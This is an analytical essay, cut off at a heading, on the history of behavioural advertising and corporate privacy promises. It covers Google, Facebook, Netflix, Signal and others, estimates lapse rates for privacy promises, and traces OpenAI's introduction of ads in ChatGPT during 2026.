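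Google became interested in individual users early on. *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, in The Nation, reports that Google first linked ads only to search queries, but in 2003 applied for a patent on generating information about users to target ads. The application described inferring details that people had left out for privacy reasons. But Google didn't launch interest-based advertising until 2009, after a year in which it made $4.2 billion in profit. In 2016, when it was even richer, it joined browsing records to named accounts.

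Amazon lost $1.4 billion in 2000, about 100 times as much as Google. It cut costs and let other sellers trade on its site. A shortage of money can push a company to find new income, but not every company turned to personal data after the dot-com crash.

### The attacks of September 2001

Zuboff also thinks that the US government's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 removed a check on the industry. In 2000 a majority of the FTC's commissioners had concluded that self-regulation wasn't enough and proposed a federal privacy law. Peter Swire, who had been President Clinton's privacy adviser, later wrote that after the attacks "everything changed" and Congress lost interest in regulating how companies used information. He added that companies put less effort into regulating themselves without the threat of a law.

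Zuboff argues that intelligence agencies also came to want the companies' data. In 2013 the CIA's chief technology officer told a conference that the agency tried to "collect everything and hang on to it forever". Amnesty International's *Surveillance Giants* (2019) similarly argues that access to such data gave governments a strong reason not to regulate the companies collecting it.

The FTC dropped its call for a law soon after the attacks. On 4 October 2001 its new chairman, Timothy Muris, said he wanted "a pause" on legislation, which CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001) described as a reversal of Clinton-era policy. But Muris had taken office in June, under a new president, and the FTC said his plans resulted from months of study. Most of that study took place before the attacks.

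In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (2001), FTC Chairman Muris called the security issues raised by the September 11 attacks "outside the purview" of the FTC. He argued against a new privacy law, saying that nobody knew how to write a good one. A 1999 law had required banks to explain their privacy practices, which produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He also worried about the cost of a law while the internet's growth was slowing, according to Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001).

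Muris proposed spending 50% more on protecting privacy and creating a national "do not call" list for people who didn't want sales calls. But he concentrated on harms such as stalking, identity theft and unwanted calls. A company that quietly built records of what people read would cause none of these, so his approach left the surveillance business largely alone.

Muris's reasons don't settle whether Swire was right about Congress. Congress had been debating new privacy laws since the 1990s, according to Fortune (2021), and had passed narrower ones. Swire's *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection* gives laws on health records and children's data as examples. But Congress had not passed a general privacy law before the attacks, and the Clinton administration's 1997 policy was that "the private sector should lead".

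In *How 9/11 changed privacy* (Schwartz, 2011), Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that concern for consumer privacy had also grown worldwide in the decade after the attacks. Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law, and 25 years later the attacks can hardly be the main reason. Zuboff herself points to lobbying, on which the four biggest technology companies and their allies spent $35.3 million in the first half of 2022.

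The September 11 attacks probably made a US privacy law less likely for some years, but there is little evidence that such a law would have stopped behavioural advertising. The European Union had had a general privacy law since 1995, and Google and Facebook ran much the same business there.

### Losing competitors

Srinivasan best explains Facebook's timing. In 2007, when hundreds of social networks were competing for users, Facebook retreated from tracking people on other websites, and it did so again in 2010. It went ahead only after it had gone public and gained more than a billion users, and its competitors had left the market.

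However, these things happened so close together that Facebook's history alone can't show which one mattered. Facebook went public in May 2012. The next month, it announced an exchange that would let advertisers reach people who had visited the advertisers' own websites. This was two years before Facebook began using its own records of people's activity on other sites, and the timing suggests that pressure from investors played a part.

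One of the coincidences Srinivasan points to is also weaker than it looks. She said in On the Media's *The Cost of Facebook's Monopoly is User Privacy* (2020) that Facebook changed course in June 2014, the same month that Google left social media. Google did announce that month that it would close Orkut, but it did so 18 days after Facebook's announcement. Google's newer network, Google+, stayed open until 2019, though few people used it.

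Competition also doesn't generally seem to protect privacy. News sites compete hard for readers, yet Princeton researchers cited by Zuboff found in 2017 that these sites carried more tracking code than any other kind. When Gmail launched in 2004 against much larger rivals, it won users by offering far more storage while scanning their mail.

Competition can help only if people notice how products differ. Users could easily see MySpace's public profiles and Beacon's messages to friends, but not the Like button's tracking, so they might not have left over the tracking even if they had had somewhere to go. Visibility may therefore explain why Facebook had to retreat in 2007 but not in 2014 just as well as the loss of competitors does.

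In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta was no longer a monopolist, partly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. That competition had not stopped Meta from putting ads in WhatsApp in June. TikTok and YouTube also rely on behavioural advertising, so switching to either would not help someone who objects to tracking.

### Investors and acquisitions

Going public did not force any of these companies to change course at once. Google listed in 2004 and waited five years to introduce behavioural advertising. Netflix listed in 2002 and refused to run ads for 20 years. The founders of Google and Facebook kept a majority of the votes, so they could have overruled other shareholders.

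The effect of an acquisition depended on how the buyer made its money, because the buyer needed a way to profit from the data it acquired. Facebook, which made most of its money from ads, broke promises that WhatsApp and Oculus had made to their users, while Amazon kept selling Ring's cameras and subscriptions. Verizon, which relied on subscriptions, had little success with the ad businesses it bought.

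### Morozov's objection

Zuboff describes surveillance capitalism as a new economic order whose imperatives are to extract data and predict behaviour. The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked this theory in a 2019 essay in *The Baffler*. *Capitalism's new clothes* (2021), from Mexico's national university, UNAM, summarises the essay in Spanish. Morozov thinks Zuboff's argument is circular, since it amounts to saying that surveillance capitalists practise surveillance capitalism because surveillance capitalism requires it.

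He also complains that Zuboff doesn't test her theory against others. She attributes the success of surveillance capitalism to deregulation and the security agencies' demand for data. But Apple, which she treats as the leading example of a better kind of capitalism, also benefited from defence spending and big investment funds, so these conditions can't explain why Google's model beat Apple's.

Morozov prefers the simpler theory that technology companies, like other companies, want long-term profit and use personal data when it helps. This explains why Amazon uses data from its Kindle e-readers both to recommend books and to sell ads, which doesn't fit neatly into either of Zuboff's categories. It also explains why Uber lost billions of dollars to beat its rivals even though data was not its main interest. If profit is the aim, Morozov argues, the industry's main business could move from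 personalised ads to cloud computing or AI. Alphabet has moved in that direction, with its cloud business growing much faster than its advertising.

Morozov is right that Zuboff's argument is circular. His criticism doesn't undermine her historical claims that a shortage of money pushed Google into advertising and that weak regulation let it continue, because we can check these against events. His own theory also has a weakness, which is that we can describe almost anything a company does afterwards as a search for profit. We can use the theory to make predictions only if we know how much a company stands to gain from using personal data.

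### How much is targeting worth?

The estimates range from almost nothing to more than double the price of an ad:

- **Ad networks' prices.** Howard Beales, who had led the FTC's privacy work under Muris, surveyed 12 ad networks about their 2009 prices. Behaviourally targeted ads cost 2.68 times as much as untargeted ones. A trade group for ad networks paid for the study.
- **People who opted out.** Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020) compared sales on an ad exchange. Ads shown to people who had opted out of behavioural advertising brought in 52% less than similar ads shown to everyone else. Only 0.23% of American ad views came from people who had opted out.
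- **Google's experiment.** In 2019 Google turned off third-party cookies for a random group of users on the 500 largest sites that used its ad software. The average site's revenue from those users fell by 52%.
- **One publisher's sales.** Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti (2019) studied millions of ad sales by a large American media company. After they allowed for things such as the user's device and location, a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4%, or 8 cents per thousand ads.

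The last two results seem to contradict each other. Google's experiment has the stronger design because it chose users at random. In the publisher's data, people without cookies may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't see. The publisher's sites may also have been unusual, because advertisers can guess a lot about a reader from the article on the page.

But Google's experiment only measured what happens when a few users lose their cookies. Advertisers can then spend their money on everyone else, so the price of reaching those few drops sharply. If everyone lost their cookies, advertisers couldn't switch to users they could target better, and many would keep buying. Britain's competition regulator reanalysed the experiment in 2020 and estimated that British publishers earned about 70% less when they couldn't sell personalised ads but their competitors could. A ban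 covering everyone would probably reduce their revenue by much less.

Publishers also share the gain with the companies between them and advertisers. A 2020 study for British advertisers found that publishers received only about half of what advertisers spent.

Large platforms have more to gain because they don't have to share as much. In a 2022 working paper, Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman, Bradley Shapiro and Robert Moakler reported experiments with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Without data from other websites and apps, the median cost of winning one extra customer would rise 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which had an interest in showing that the data was valuable.

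When Apple let iPhone users refuse tracking by apps in 2021, it unintentionally ran a partial version of the deletion test from the first section. Meta said the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or about 8% of its 2021 revenue, though it had reason to estimate high because it was campaigning against the change. Its revenue fell by 1% in 2022 and grew by 16% in 2023. But Meta lost only data about what iPhone users did outside its own apps, so it kept the records it probably depends on most.

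These numbers suggest that behavioural advertising was always likely to attract a company with billions of signed-in users and its own ad business. They also help explain why phone companies, which had to buy an ad business and compete with Google, gave up. They don't explain why Facebook waited until 2014 when it could have profited from the Like button in 2010. Profit explains whether companies adopted behavioural advertising better than it explains when, which depended more on competitors, public anger and what users could see.

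### Companies that refused, or refused for a while

**Wikipedia** faced the same crash as Google. Its owner, a small internet company called Bomis, ran short of money and laid off Wikipedia's only paid editor in early 2002. After the editor suggested that the site might run ads, many of its Spanish volunteers left to start their own encyclopedia. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales promised not to run ads, and in 2003 he handed the site to a new non-profit foundation, which now raises well over $100 million a year, mostly in donations. Unlike Google's users, Wikipedia's volunteers wrote the product and could leave with a copy of it.

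**Signal**, an encrypted messaging app, belongs to a non-profit foundation that Brian Acton helped start in 2018 with $50 million of his own money, after leaving Facebook. Signal has no ads and keeps almost no data about its users. It is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with WhatsApp, which Acton also co-founded, because the two apps do much the same thing and WhatsApp uses Signal's encryption, but WhatsApp belongs to an advertising company. Signal expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025, which donations can cover, but WhatsApp has many times more users and would cost much more to run.

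**DuckDuckGo**, a search engine, sells contextual ads and says it has been profitable since 2014. It has outside investors who want a return, so investors alone don't force a company to track people. But people use DuckDuckGo mainly for its privacy, which tracking would destroy. It did once make an exception for Microsoft, which supplies its ads. In 2022 a researcher found that DuckDuckGo's browser let some Microsoft trackers through on other websites because of a contract between the two companies. DuckDuckGo ended the exception within months.

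**Apple** can afford to block other companies' tracking because it earned about 74% of its revenue from devices in its 2025 financial year, and privacy helps to sell iPhones. It has also sold ads in its App Store since 2016, and targets some of them using what people have downloaded and bought. In 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million for how it applied its tracking rules to other companies' apps. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine on its devices, so Apple earned a large income from Google's ads while limiting how other apps could track people.

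**Netflix** changed course under financial pressure. In January 2020 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said it would stay out of advertising and the controversy about exploiting users. In April 2022 Netflix reported its first loss of subscribers in more than ten years, and its shares fell 35% in a day. Hastings said he was open to ads, and they arrived that November on a cheaper subscription. Netflix has since let advertisers use outside companies' data to choose who sees their ads. It is still far from a surveillance business, since ads brought in a little over $1.5 billion of its $45 billion in revenue in 2025.

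Non-profit ownership doesn't guarantee restraint. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, belongs to a non-profit foundation but gets most of its income from Google. In 2024 it bought an advertising technology company, and in 2025 it removed its promise never to sell users' data. It said some legal definitions of "selling" were too broad for it to keep making that promise.

The table compares these companies with three that changed course:

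| Company and date | Did its owners want a return? | Was it under new financial pressure? | Main income | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Yes | No | Search ads | Began behavioural advertising |
| Verizon, 2012 | Yes | No | Subscriptions | Tracked customers for ads |
| Facebook, 2014 | Yes | No | Ads | Used records from other sites |
| Netflix, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Subscriptions | Introduced ads |
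| Mozilla, 2024–25 | No | Yes, since a court case threatened Google's payments | Google's payments | Bought an ad company and dropped a promise |
| Apple, 2021 | Yes | No | Devices | Limited tracking by others |
| DuckDuckGo, since 2008 | Yes | No | Contextual ads | Refused to profile users |
| Signal, since 2018 | No | No, but it needs donations | Donations and Acton's money | Refused ads |
| Wikipedia, 2002 | Yes, until 2003 | Yes | Its owner's money, then donations | Refused ads |

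Google's change in 2009 shows that companies can start behavioural advertising without being in financial trouble, and Wikipedia shows that financial trouble doesn't always lead to ads. But nine cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, because even four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and law and competition varied as well. The conditions aren't independent either. Acton, for example, made Signal a non-profit because he already cared about privacy.

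The list also leaves out companies that refused and then failed. Ello, a social network that was briefly famous in 2014, wrote a ban on selling ads or users' data into its charter. It never attracted enough people to threaten Facebook, and it closed in 2023.

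## How often, and how fast, did warnings come true and promises lapse?

The earlier tables contain 16 warnings about personal data and 14 promises that are clear enough to pool. The totals below are this reference's own count, and another scorer would get somewhat different results.

The 16 warnings leave out claims that nobody could score, forecasts by sceptics, and claims about competition, such as Harbour's forecast that Google would come to dominate advertising. They also leave out Ohm's two supporting arguments about money, complaints about things a company was already doing or had announced, and the undated belief that smart speakers secretly listen. The forecast that Google would combine DoubleClick's data with its own is counted once, dated from April 2007.

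### Warnings

Seven of the 16 warnings came true, six came true in part and three did not. The critics' success rate is therefore 44%, or 81% if partial successes count.

| What critics warned of | Warnings | Came true | In part | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining records from different services | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Using records to choose ads | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Access by police or governments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
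| Selling or passing records to others | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recording what people say or where they go | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Breaking the law | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Critics' warnings were most accurate about combining data and least accurate about selling it. The only warning about selling data that came true concerned outside developers on Facebook, not Facebook itself. Most warnings about governments came true only in part, because officials got less data than critics had feared or got it by another route.

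The table has no row for harm because these critics mostly predicted what companies would do, not who would suffer.

The 13 warnings that came true at least in part took a median of seven years. The warning about WhatsApp users' data took the least time, two years and five months, and the one about governments having email scanned took the most, about 11 years. The seven that came fully true took a median of nine years and two months.

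A warning can therefore look exaggerated for years before it comes true. Five years after each warning, only five of the 16 had come true even in part, two of them fully. After about ten years, 12 of the 15 that were old enough to check had come true at least in part. But none of the critics set a deadline, which made it easier for them to be right eventually.

Regulators can be just as slow to confirm a complaint. *Ireland fines Google €403m over location data flagged in 2018* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine, for using people's locations in advertising, came nearly eight years after the problem was first raised.

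ITIF's list of "privacy panics" provides a rough check, since ITIF chose technologies that it thought had raised overblown fears. Of the six main warnings, three came true, two came true in part and one failed. That gives 50% on the strict count and 83% on the lenient one, close to the critics' own record, though six is a small sample.

### Promises

The next table shows how many years each of the 14 promises lasted or, if it still holds, its age in December 2026. Two, Facebook's on the Like button and Comcast's, were statements about current practice that appear in the earlier tables reworded as promises.

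| Promise | Years | Status |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile will not sell locations to "shady middlemen" | 0.6 | Lapsed |
| Facebook will not use cookies to collect private information | 2.8 | Lapsed |
| Facebook will not change its terms without users' permission | 3.8 | Lapsed |
| Only groups that Facebook members choose will see their information | 4.0 | Lapsed |
| Facebook will not use Like-button data for ads | 4.0 | Lapsed |
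| Verizon will track customers for ads only with their consent | 4.3 | Lapsed |
| Oculus users will not need to log into Facebook | 6.6 | Lapsed |
| Advertisers will honour Do Not Track | At most 6.9 | Lapsed |
| Google will target DoubleClick's ads only with data that doesn't identify people | 9.0 | Lapsed |
| Facebook will keep WhatsApp free of ads | 11.3 | Lapsed |
| Comcast will not sell individual browsing histories | 9.7 | Holds |
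| Only the people in a WhatsApp conversation can read it | 10.7 | Holds |
| Ads will not interrupt WhatsApp conversations | 12.8 | Holds |
| Amazon will not sell customers' information without notice and a choice | 25.6 | Holds |

Ten of the 14 promises (71%) lapsed. T-Mobile's is a borderline case because the company did stop selling locations later in 2019. Its promise counts as a lapse here because a bounty hunter could still buy a customer's location seven months after the company made it.

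Six of the seven promises about ads or tracking for ads lapsed, along with three of the four about what users could control or who could see their information. Promises about selling data held up better. Amazon and Comcast have kept theirs, as far as outsiders can tell, and T-Mobile eventually did what it had promised. This fits companies' incentive to keep records to themselves, described in the first section.

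### What to do with promises that still hold

The ten lapsed promises lasted a median of a little over four years. This is a poor guide to how long promises last, because it leaves out the ones still in force.

Counting the other four promises as kept would be the opposite mistake. Amazon could start selling customer lists next year. WhatsApp's promise to stay free of ads had held for 11 years in May 2025, and it lapsed a month later. Statisticians call a promise that still holds "censored", because we know only that it has lasted at least this long.

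The usual solution is to count years as well as promises. Each promise contributes the years for which it held, whether or not it later lapsed. The ten lapsed promises held for 53.3 years between them, and the other four have held for 58.8 years so far, which makes 112.1 promise-years. Dividing lapses by promise-years gives a yearly rate, h:

h = 10 ÷ 112.1 ≈ 0.089

So about 9% of the promises in force lapsed each year. If that rate, h, stayed the same, 91 out of 100 promises would survive the first year and about 83 the second, since the second year's 9% applies only to the remaining 91. Because promises can lapse on any day, not only at year's end, the exact share that survives for t years is exp(−ht), where exp is the exponential function. The chance that a promise lapses within t years is 1 − exp(−ht).

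For five years, ht is 0.089 × 5 ≈ 0.446. The share that survives is exp(−0.446) ≈ 0.64, so the chance of a lapse is about 36%. The table compares the formula with what happened to the 14 promises:

| Time since the promise | Chance of a lapse from the formula | Promises that had lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| 2 years | 16% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| 5 years | 36% | 6 of 14 (43%) |
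| 10 years | 59% | 9 of 13 (69%) |

The last row leaves out Comcast's promise, which is not quite ten years old.

The formula gives too low a figure at five and ten years, mainly because of Amazon's promise, which makes up almost a quarter of the promise-years. Without it, h rises to 11.6%, and the formula gives 44% at five years and 69% at ten, almost exactly what happened. This suggests that promises differ, and that a single rate doesn't show that companies have little reason to break some of them. Amazon's promise should not be left out on that account.

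The same method gives a rate of 8.8% a year for warnings. Thirteen came true at least in part and three haven't, and the waiting times for all 16 add up to about 148 years. The rate is similar to the one for promises, partly by coincidence and partly because some events count in both. In June 2016, for example, Google fulfilled a warning and broke a promise when it joined browsing records to named accounts.

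### How far to trust the 9%

With only ten lapses, the 95% confidence interval for h runs from about 4% to 16% a year, assuming lapses happened independently at a constant rate. The chance of a lapse within five years could then be anywhere from 19% to 56%.

The lapses weren't independent, either. Facebook and the companies it bought account for 56 of the 112 promise-years and six of the ten lapses. Their promises lapsed at a rate of 10.7% a year, against 7.1% for everyone else's. That difference could be due to chance, but much of the pooled rate still comes from one company under one founder.

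Selection bias is a bigger problem, because journalists rarely write about promises that companies keep. Suppose a researcher finds eight promises, six of which have lapsed, a rate of 75%. If companies also kept 12 promises that nobody recorded, the true rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%.

The yearly rate moves the same way. Nobody knows how many promises are missing from the table of 14, but suppose there are 12, each kept for ten years. Those would add 120 promise-years and no lapses, which would lower the rate to 10 ÷ 232.1, or 4.3% a year, and the chance of a lapse within five years from 36% to 19%.

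The count so far leaves out some promises, including three refusals to run ads from the previous section that have rough dates. Wikipedia's has lasted about 24 years, Ello's lasted about nine until the company closed, and Netflix's lasted less than three. Adding them brings the total to 11 lapses in about 148 promise-years, or 7.4% a year, which implies a 31% chance of a lapse within five years.

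Unrecorded lapses would instead make the 9% rate too low. Outsiders learned what Beacon was sending to Facebook only because a researcher examined the traffic. A company that quietly breaks a promise on its own servers can appear to be keeping it for years. I suspect more kept promises than broken ones are missing, because companies make many dull promises that they never have a reason to break. That would make 9% too high for an average promise, though not necessarily for one that keeps a company from making a lot of money.

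### Studies of thousands of privacy policies

A better sample would start with every company's promises, not just the ones that became news. Researchers have come closest by collecting old privacy policies from the Internet Archive's stored copies of web pages.

Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, built the largest collection. They took every website among the 100,000 most visited between 2009 and 2019, looked for an archived copy of its homepage from each half-year, and followed the link to its privacy policy. A program trained on hand-labelled examples then removed pages that weren't privacy policies. This left 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 sites, going back over two decades.

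Anyone who assumed that a site didn't use web beacons because its privacy policy didn't mention them would usually have been wrong. An earlier study had found these tiny invisible tracking images on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites, but only 25.8% of the collection's 2019 policies mentioned them. Some sites may have left the explanation to another company, since about a fifth also linked to someone else's policy.

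Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, used a smaller collection of 56,416 policies from 1996 to 2021. Between 2005 and 2017, about 20% of sites changed at least one sentence of their policy in any given month. At that rate, a typical site would edit its policy about every five months. Most of these edits are probably trivial, but companies can and often do rewrite the documents that contain their privacy promises.

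Users have little say when policies change. Among the 2021 policies that described how users would be notified of changes, 12% offered a new chance to opt in, 34% offered no choice, and 54% didn't specify. Only 22% of the policies with a statement about changes included a promise to notify users personally.

Wagner also found that the share of policies stating that the site passes identifiable personal information to other companies fell from 61% in 2009 to 48% in 2021, while the share that mentioned sharing data without saying whether it was identifiable rose from 42% to 45%. (One policy can contain both kinds of statement.) Wagner concludes that policies were becoming vaguer and that companies weren't necessarily sharing less. Vaguer wording probably explains part of the fall, but a rise of three points can't account for most of a fall of 13, so some sites may have cut back on sharing.

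*More Data Types More Problems* (2023) used the larger collection to track the kinds of data that policies mention. It dropped sentences containing a negative, so that "we do not collect your location" wouldn't count as collecting it. Mentions of sensitive data, such as health and location, became more common, partly because new privacy laws make companies list what they collect.

The newest study, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), covers 74 versions of privacy policies from nine AI providers, along with supplementary documents from Google and Meta. Between versions, 3,463 sentences were added, deleted or changed. OpenAI had 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. Anthropic had 13 in a little over two years.

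Most of the changes that Tao and colleagues could explain followed product launches or pressure from regulators, and companies often responded to regulators late. Some changes weakened earlier statements. The French company Mistral first wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its training data, then changed the phrase to "good practices". Other changes gave users more information and control, as OpenAI's did after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023.

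None of these studies measures how often promises lapsed. They track what companies wrote, so they miss changes in conduct that weren't reflected in the text, and they don't separate broken promises from clearer descriptions of old practices. They do cover ordinary companies that never had a scandal, and their texts also changed often and tended to become longer and less definite.

### Do binding commitments last longer?

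Early evidence from the US suggests that binding commitments do not last longer than promises a company can delete, even though a regulator or court can enforce them. By the FTC's account, Facebook broke its 2012 order after four months, the fastest lapse in any of the tables. In August 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken an FTC order less than a year old by wrongly telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with its second order, which Meta disputed.

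These cases make binding commitments look worse than they are. The FTC imposes orders on companies that it already suspects of deceiving people, and it then has audits and a legal reason to keep looking, whereas nobody audited Verizon's promise to the Senate. The three orders also covered how a company described its privacy practices across all its products, which leaves many ways to break them.

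Google's commitment about Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, was much narrower. When Google wanted to buy the company, the European Commission worried that Fitbit's health data would give Google's advertising business an even larger lead. European Commission's *Commission clears acquisition of Fitbit by Google, subject to conditions* (2020) sets out what Google agreed to:

- Google will not use health and wellness data from Fitbit's devices, including location data and anything users type in, for its ads.
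- It will store this data in a "data silo", separate from the data it uses for advertising.
- It will let users decide whether other Google services, such as Maps and YouTube, can use the data.

These terms apply only to users in the European Economic Area and last for ten years, though the Commission can extend the one on ads by up to ten more. Google could not complete the purchase until an outside trustee was in place with access to its records and staff. The Commission approved ING Bank for this role on 13 January 2021 (European Commission, *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*). The law firm Linklaters called the length of the remedy unprecedented (*Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance*).

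This silo is close to the audited firewall that Harbour suggested for DoubleClick in 2007. Like the FTC that year, the Commission said that users' privacy was outside the scope of merger control. It justified the silo only as a way to prevent harm to Google's rivals in advertising.

Privacy International's *European Commission green lights Google and Fitbit merger* called the decision disappointing and warned that it would extend Google's power into "wearables and sensitive health data". Google did enter that market, but there is no public evidence that it has used the data for ads. In 2026 it renamed the Fitbit app Google Health and wrote that "we continue to keep this commitment". Google also says on a help page that it keeps users' health data separate from its ads data. Both statements come from Google, and the trustee reports to the Commission, not to the public.

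The commitment has been in force for about 5.9 years. Under the formula, an ordinary promise with the 9% lapse rate would have had a 59% chance of lasting that long. Google's commitments to Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, about replacing cookies were in force for 3.7 years. The CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* records regular progress reports by Google and checks by a monitoring trustee. Both cases are encouraging, but two ordinary promises would have had about a 42% chance of both lasting as long as these did.

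Users outside Europe may provide a better test. Google's statements about health data don't limit the promise to Europeans, but for most people elsewhere no merger condition requires Google to keep it. If Google one day starts using Americans' health data for ads but not Europeans', that would be good evidence that the merger condition made the difference.

#### Merger remedies

We have no full count of the promises, but we do have one for some merger remedies, the conditions that regulators attach to mergers. FTC (2017) examined all 89 of the agency's merger orders from 2006 to 2012, whether or not anyone had complained about them. FTC staff studied 50 of the orders in detail, interviewing nearly 200 businesses and collecting sales data. They judged about 83% of the remedies in this group to be successes or qualified successes. In the rest, competition did not return to its level before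 the merger.

The FTC's 83% figure is a poor estimate of the chance that Google will keep its word about Fitbit, because the FTC was judging its own orders and measured competition rather than compliance. Most of the orders also required a company to sell part of its business, which it does once and can't easily undo, whereas Google has to keep Fitbit data out of its ads every day for ten years. The FTC found that remedies worked particularly well when the company sold a whole operating business, which suggests that the best commitments leave a company the fewest later decisions, and WhatsApp's encryption has lasted for a similar reason.

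#### Does enforcement change what companies do?

*ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2025) checked 2,400 websites every month for nine months and scored, from 0 to 1, how well their cookie banners matched what their privacy policies said about users' choices. For example, a site whose policy said it was easy to refuse scored higher if its banner had a visible "Reject all" button.

The median score was 0.09 higher for European sites than for American ones. The software failed to find a banner on many more American sites than European ones, but Guo estimated that this could change the gap by at most 0.02. After regulators announced enforcement action, the share of sites with a visible "Reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points and the average match between words and banners rose by 0.04. Enforcement therefore seems to bring companies' conduct slightly closer to their words. Guo couldn't observe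 what happened to the data after someone clicked "Reject all".

The Fitbit commitment lasts ten years, until about the end of 2030, unless the Commission extends the part on ads. That is a sensible length, since all three earlier warnings about combining data came true sooner. But Google kept its DoubleClick data separate for more than eight years without being ordered to, so the years after the commitment expires may be more informative than the years before.

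## Have AI companies followed the same path with advertising and personal data?

The rates above come mostly from search engines, social networks and phone companies. AI chatbots are a new test because the critics' warnings and the companies' promises can be dated, and some of the outcomes are already known. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages in far more detail than they would type into a search engine.

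### The warnings

In May 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said at Harvard that he hated ads, thought of them as "a last resort" and found combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling". Like Google's founders in 1998, he criticized ads before his company sold any. But he had not promised to avoid them, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had run out of alternatives when it turned to ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion, so it had other income, but its costs were enormous.

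Privacy International gave the clearest early warning in *From chatbots to adbots*, published on 18 November 2024. OpenAI had said it wasn't currently interested in putting ads in ChatGPT, and the group advised readers to take this "with a pinch of salt". It also warned that chat logs could be valuable for personalising ads, because people reveal things like health problems in them.

The group based its forecast on the claim that search results, Facebook and Instagram had all started without ads. This is wrong about Facebook, which sold banner ads in its first years, but right about the other two. The group also had more direct evidence, since Microsoft was already showing ads in its Copilot chatbot and OpenAI had hired a former leader of Google's search advertising business. The forecast was therefore easier to make than the one Gmail's critics made in 2004.

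Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the *Financial Times* that the company was considering ads, then said it had "no active plans" for them. A year later, Google's Gemini was catching up with ChatGPT. PPC Land reported that on 2 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponing the ads. If competition restrained OpenAI, as Srinivasan argued it had Facebook, the effect lasted about six weeks.

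### From a sponsored link to an ad platform

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the ads on 16 January. Its author, Fidji Simo, ran OpenAI's consumer products and had earlier run the Facebook app. The post set out five principles, one of which, that ads would support OpenAI's mission, is too vague to check. The other four were:

- **Answers:** Ads would not influence what ChatGPT says, and OpenAI would label them clearly.
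- **Privacy:** OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data.
- **Control:** Users could turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and OpenAI would always offer a way to avoid ads.
- **Time:** OpenAI would not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, and would put their trust above revenue.

Ads appeared on 9 February, below ChatGPT's answers, for logged-in American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan.

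Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned that day. In a *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*, she recalled that Facebook had once promised people control over their data and a vote on its policies. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles, but thought later ones might not, because the business created "strong incentives to override its own rules". She didn't think all ads were wrong. She suggested charging businesses more to fund free access, or giving an independent board binding power over the use of chat data.

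John Battelle, a journalist who wrote a history of Google, made a similar forecast the next day. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) called the sponsored links "harmless enough" but predicted that over the next few years they would become an increasingly sophisticated platform that would "probably make Instagram look tame".

OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's advertising within months. On 21 April it let advertisers pay per click instead of per showing. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, argued that advertisers could now compare ChatGPT directly with Google and Meta, and that OpenAI would have to change its products if the comparison went badly. In May OpenAI opened Ads Manager, which lets small businesses buy ads themselves. By late August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) listed location targeting, "custom audiences" and bidding for purchases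 instead of clicks.

In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an AI agent that a business has paid for, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) then introduced ads with several pictures, which run while ChatGPT is generating an image, and added companies that measure whether ads work. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), one of these companies found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than through its usual search ads. OpenAI chose to publicise this figure, so it probably isn't typical.

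Revenue grew just as quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* put OpenAI's annualized ad revenue at $100 million in March, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion on 31 August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported $3 billion by early December, though Friar put it at $2 billion before the Christmas shopping season.

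These are annualised rates, which scale revenue from a short period up to a full year. A smooth curve through them suggests that OpenAI will earn somewhat less than $1 billion from ads in 2026. PPC Land reported an internal target of $2.4 billion.

#### Is OpenAI a surveillance business?

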